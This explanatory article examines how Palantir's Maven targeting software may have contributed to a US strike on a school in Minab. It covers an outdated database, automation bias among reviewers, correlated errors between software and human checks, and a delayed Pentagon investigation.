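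The failure to update the database best explains why the school was on the list. That kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officials had the wrong location for their intended target and that databases which should have shown the embassy's new address were out of date. Several reviews failed to catch the error then, too.

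Over-reliance on AI may help explain why the school stayed on the list. If people who could have checked the file left that to Maven, they showed automation bias. The evidence that they did comes from a few anonymous officials who described "some" personnel this way, and nobody has said whether any of those personnel handled the Minab file. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice could see the aircraft, but a Centcom reviewer who relied on the file saw only what earlier analysts had put in it.

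Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the software may have been poorly designed for its users. It is unconfirmed whether Maven displayed a target last checked in 2019 the same way as one checked that morning. If it did, it had the same fault as the GPS receiver near Kandahar, which displayed two different kinds of position in the same way.

Maven may also have contributed by making such a large first attack practical. Without it, planners might have struck fewer sites and examined each for longer. That would not necessarily have saved the school, because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list and the site was classified as part of the IRGC. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but the people who approved the strike believed the same wrong record as everyone before them.

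The Pentagon's findings could settle several of these points. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished, and they appear to have remained so in early December.

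### Using AI to recheck the intelligence

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the work, they look for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and they have already caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many anomalies the functions had caught or how many errors they had missed.

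Other changes are less certain. The Washington Post reported in March that the US military had assigned more analysts to vet targets after the war began. According to The Decoder, some targeting specialists want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. It is unconfirmed whether Maven now includes this check, or whether the Pentagon has restored any of its civilian-harm staff. The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded Maven's use. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it an official programme and pushed for all the services to adopt it by September.

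Whether the new functions add an independent check depends on what information they use. A second look at the same record tends to repeat the first mistake, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who sees the same image as the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 sites are wrongly classified and that human reviewers and the software each catch 80% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, an average of 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 errors remain. If both miss the same sites, 2 errors remain, as many as with human review alone.

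At Minab, a checking function that read only the main database would have missed the error because the entry was consistent, though wrong. With access to the analyst's 2019 note, a recent commercial image or the school's website, it would have had a good chance of finding the conflict. Software suits this work because it can search every file on a list without getting tired or assuming that a colleague has already done it. The check would still not be fully independent, since the same company's product would also have recommended the target. A check by a civilian-harm team that started from a map of schools and hospitals would be more independent.

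The new functions could also make people rely on Maven more. Some Centcom personnel trusted it to find stale data, although Palantir says that was not its function. Now that it does look for such data, a file without a warning will seem even safer. The screen could show which sources the software had searched and the date of the newest one, so that reviewers could tell when a file had no warning only because the software had found no recent picture.

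Larry Lewis, who compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them.

The Pentagon could test the new functions without waiting for another mistaken strike. It could add known errors, such as clinics still listed as barracks, to a copy of the database and count how many the software finds. It should then give the same files to two groups of reviewers and tell only one group that the software has already cleared them. If that group finds fewer of the errors the software missed, the recheck is replacing some of the human checking it was supposed to support.
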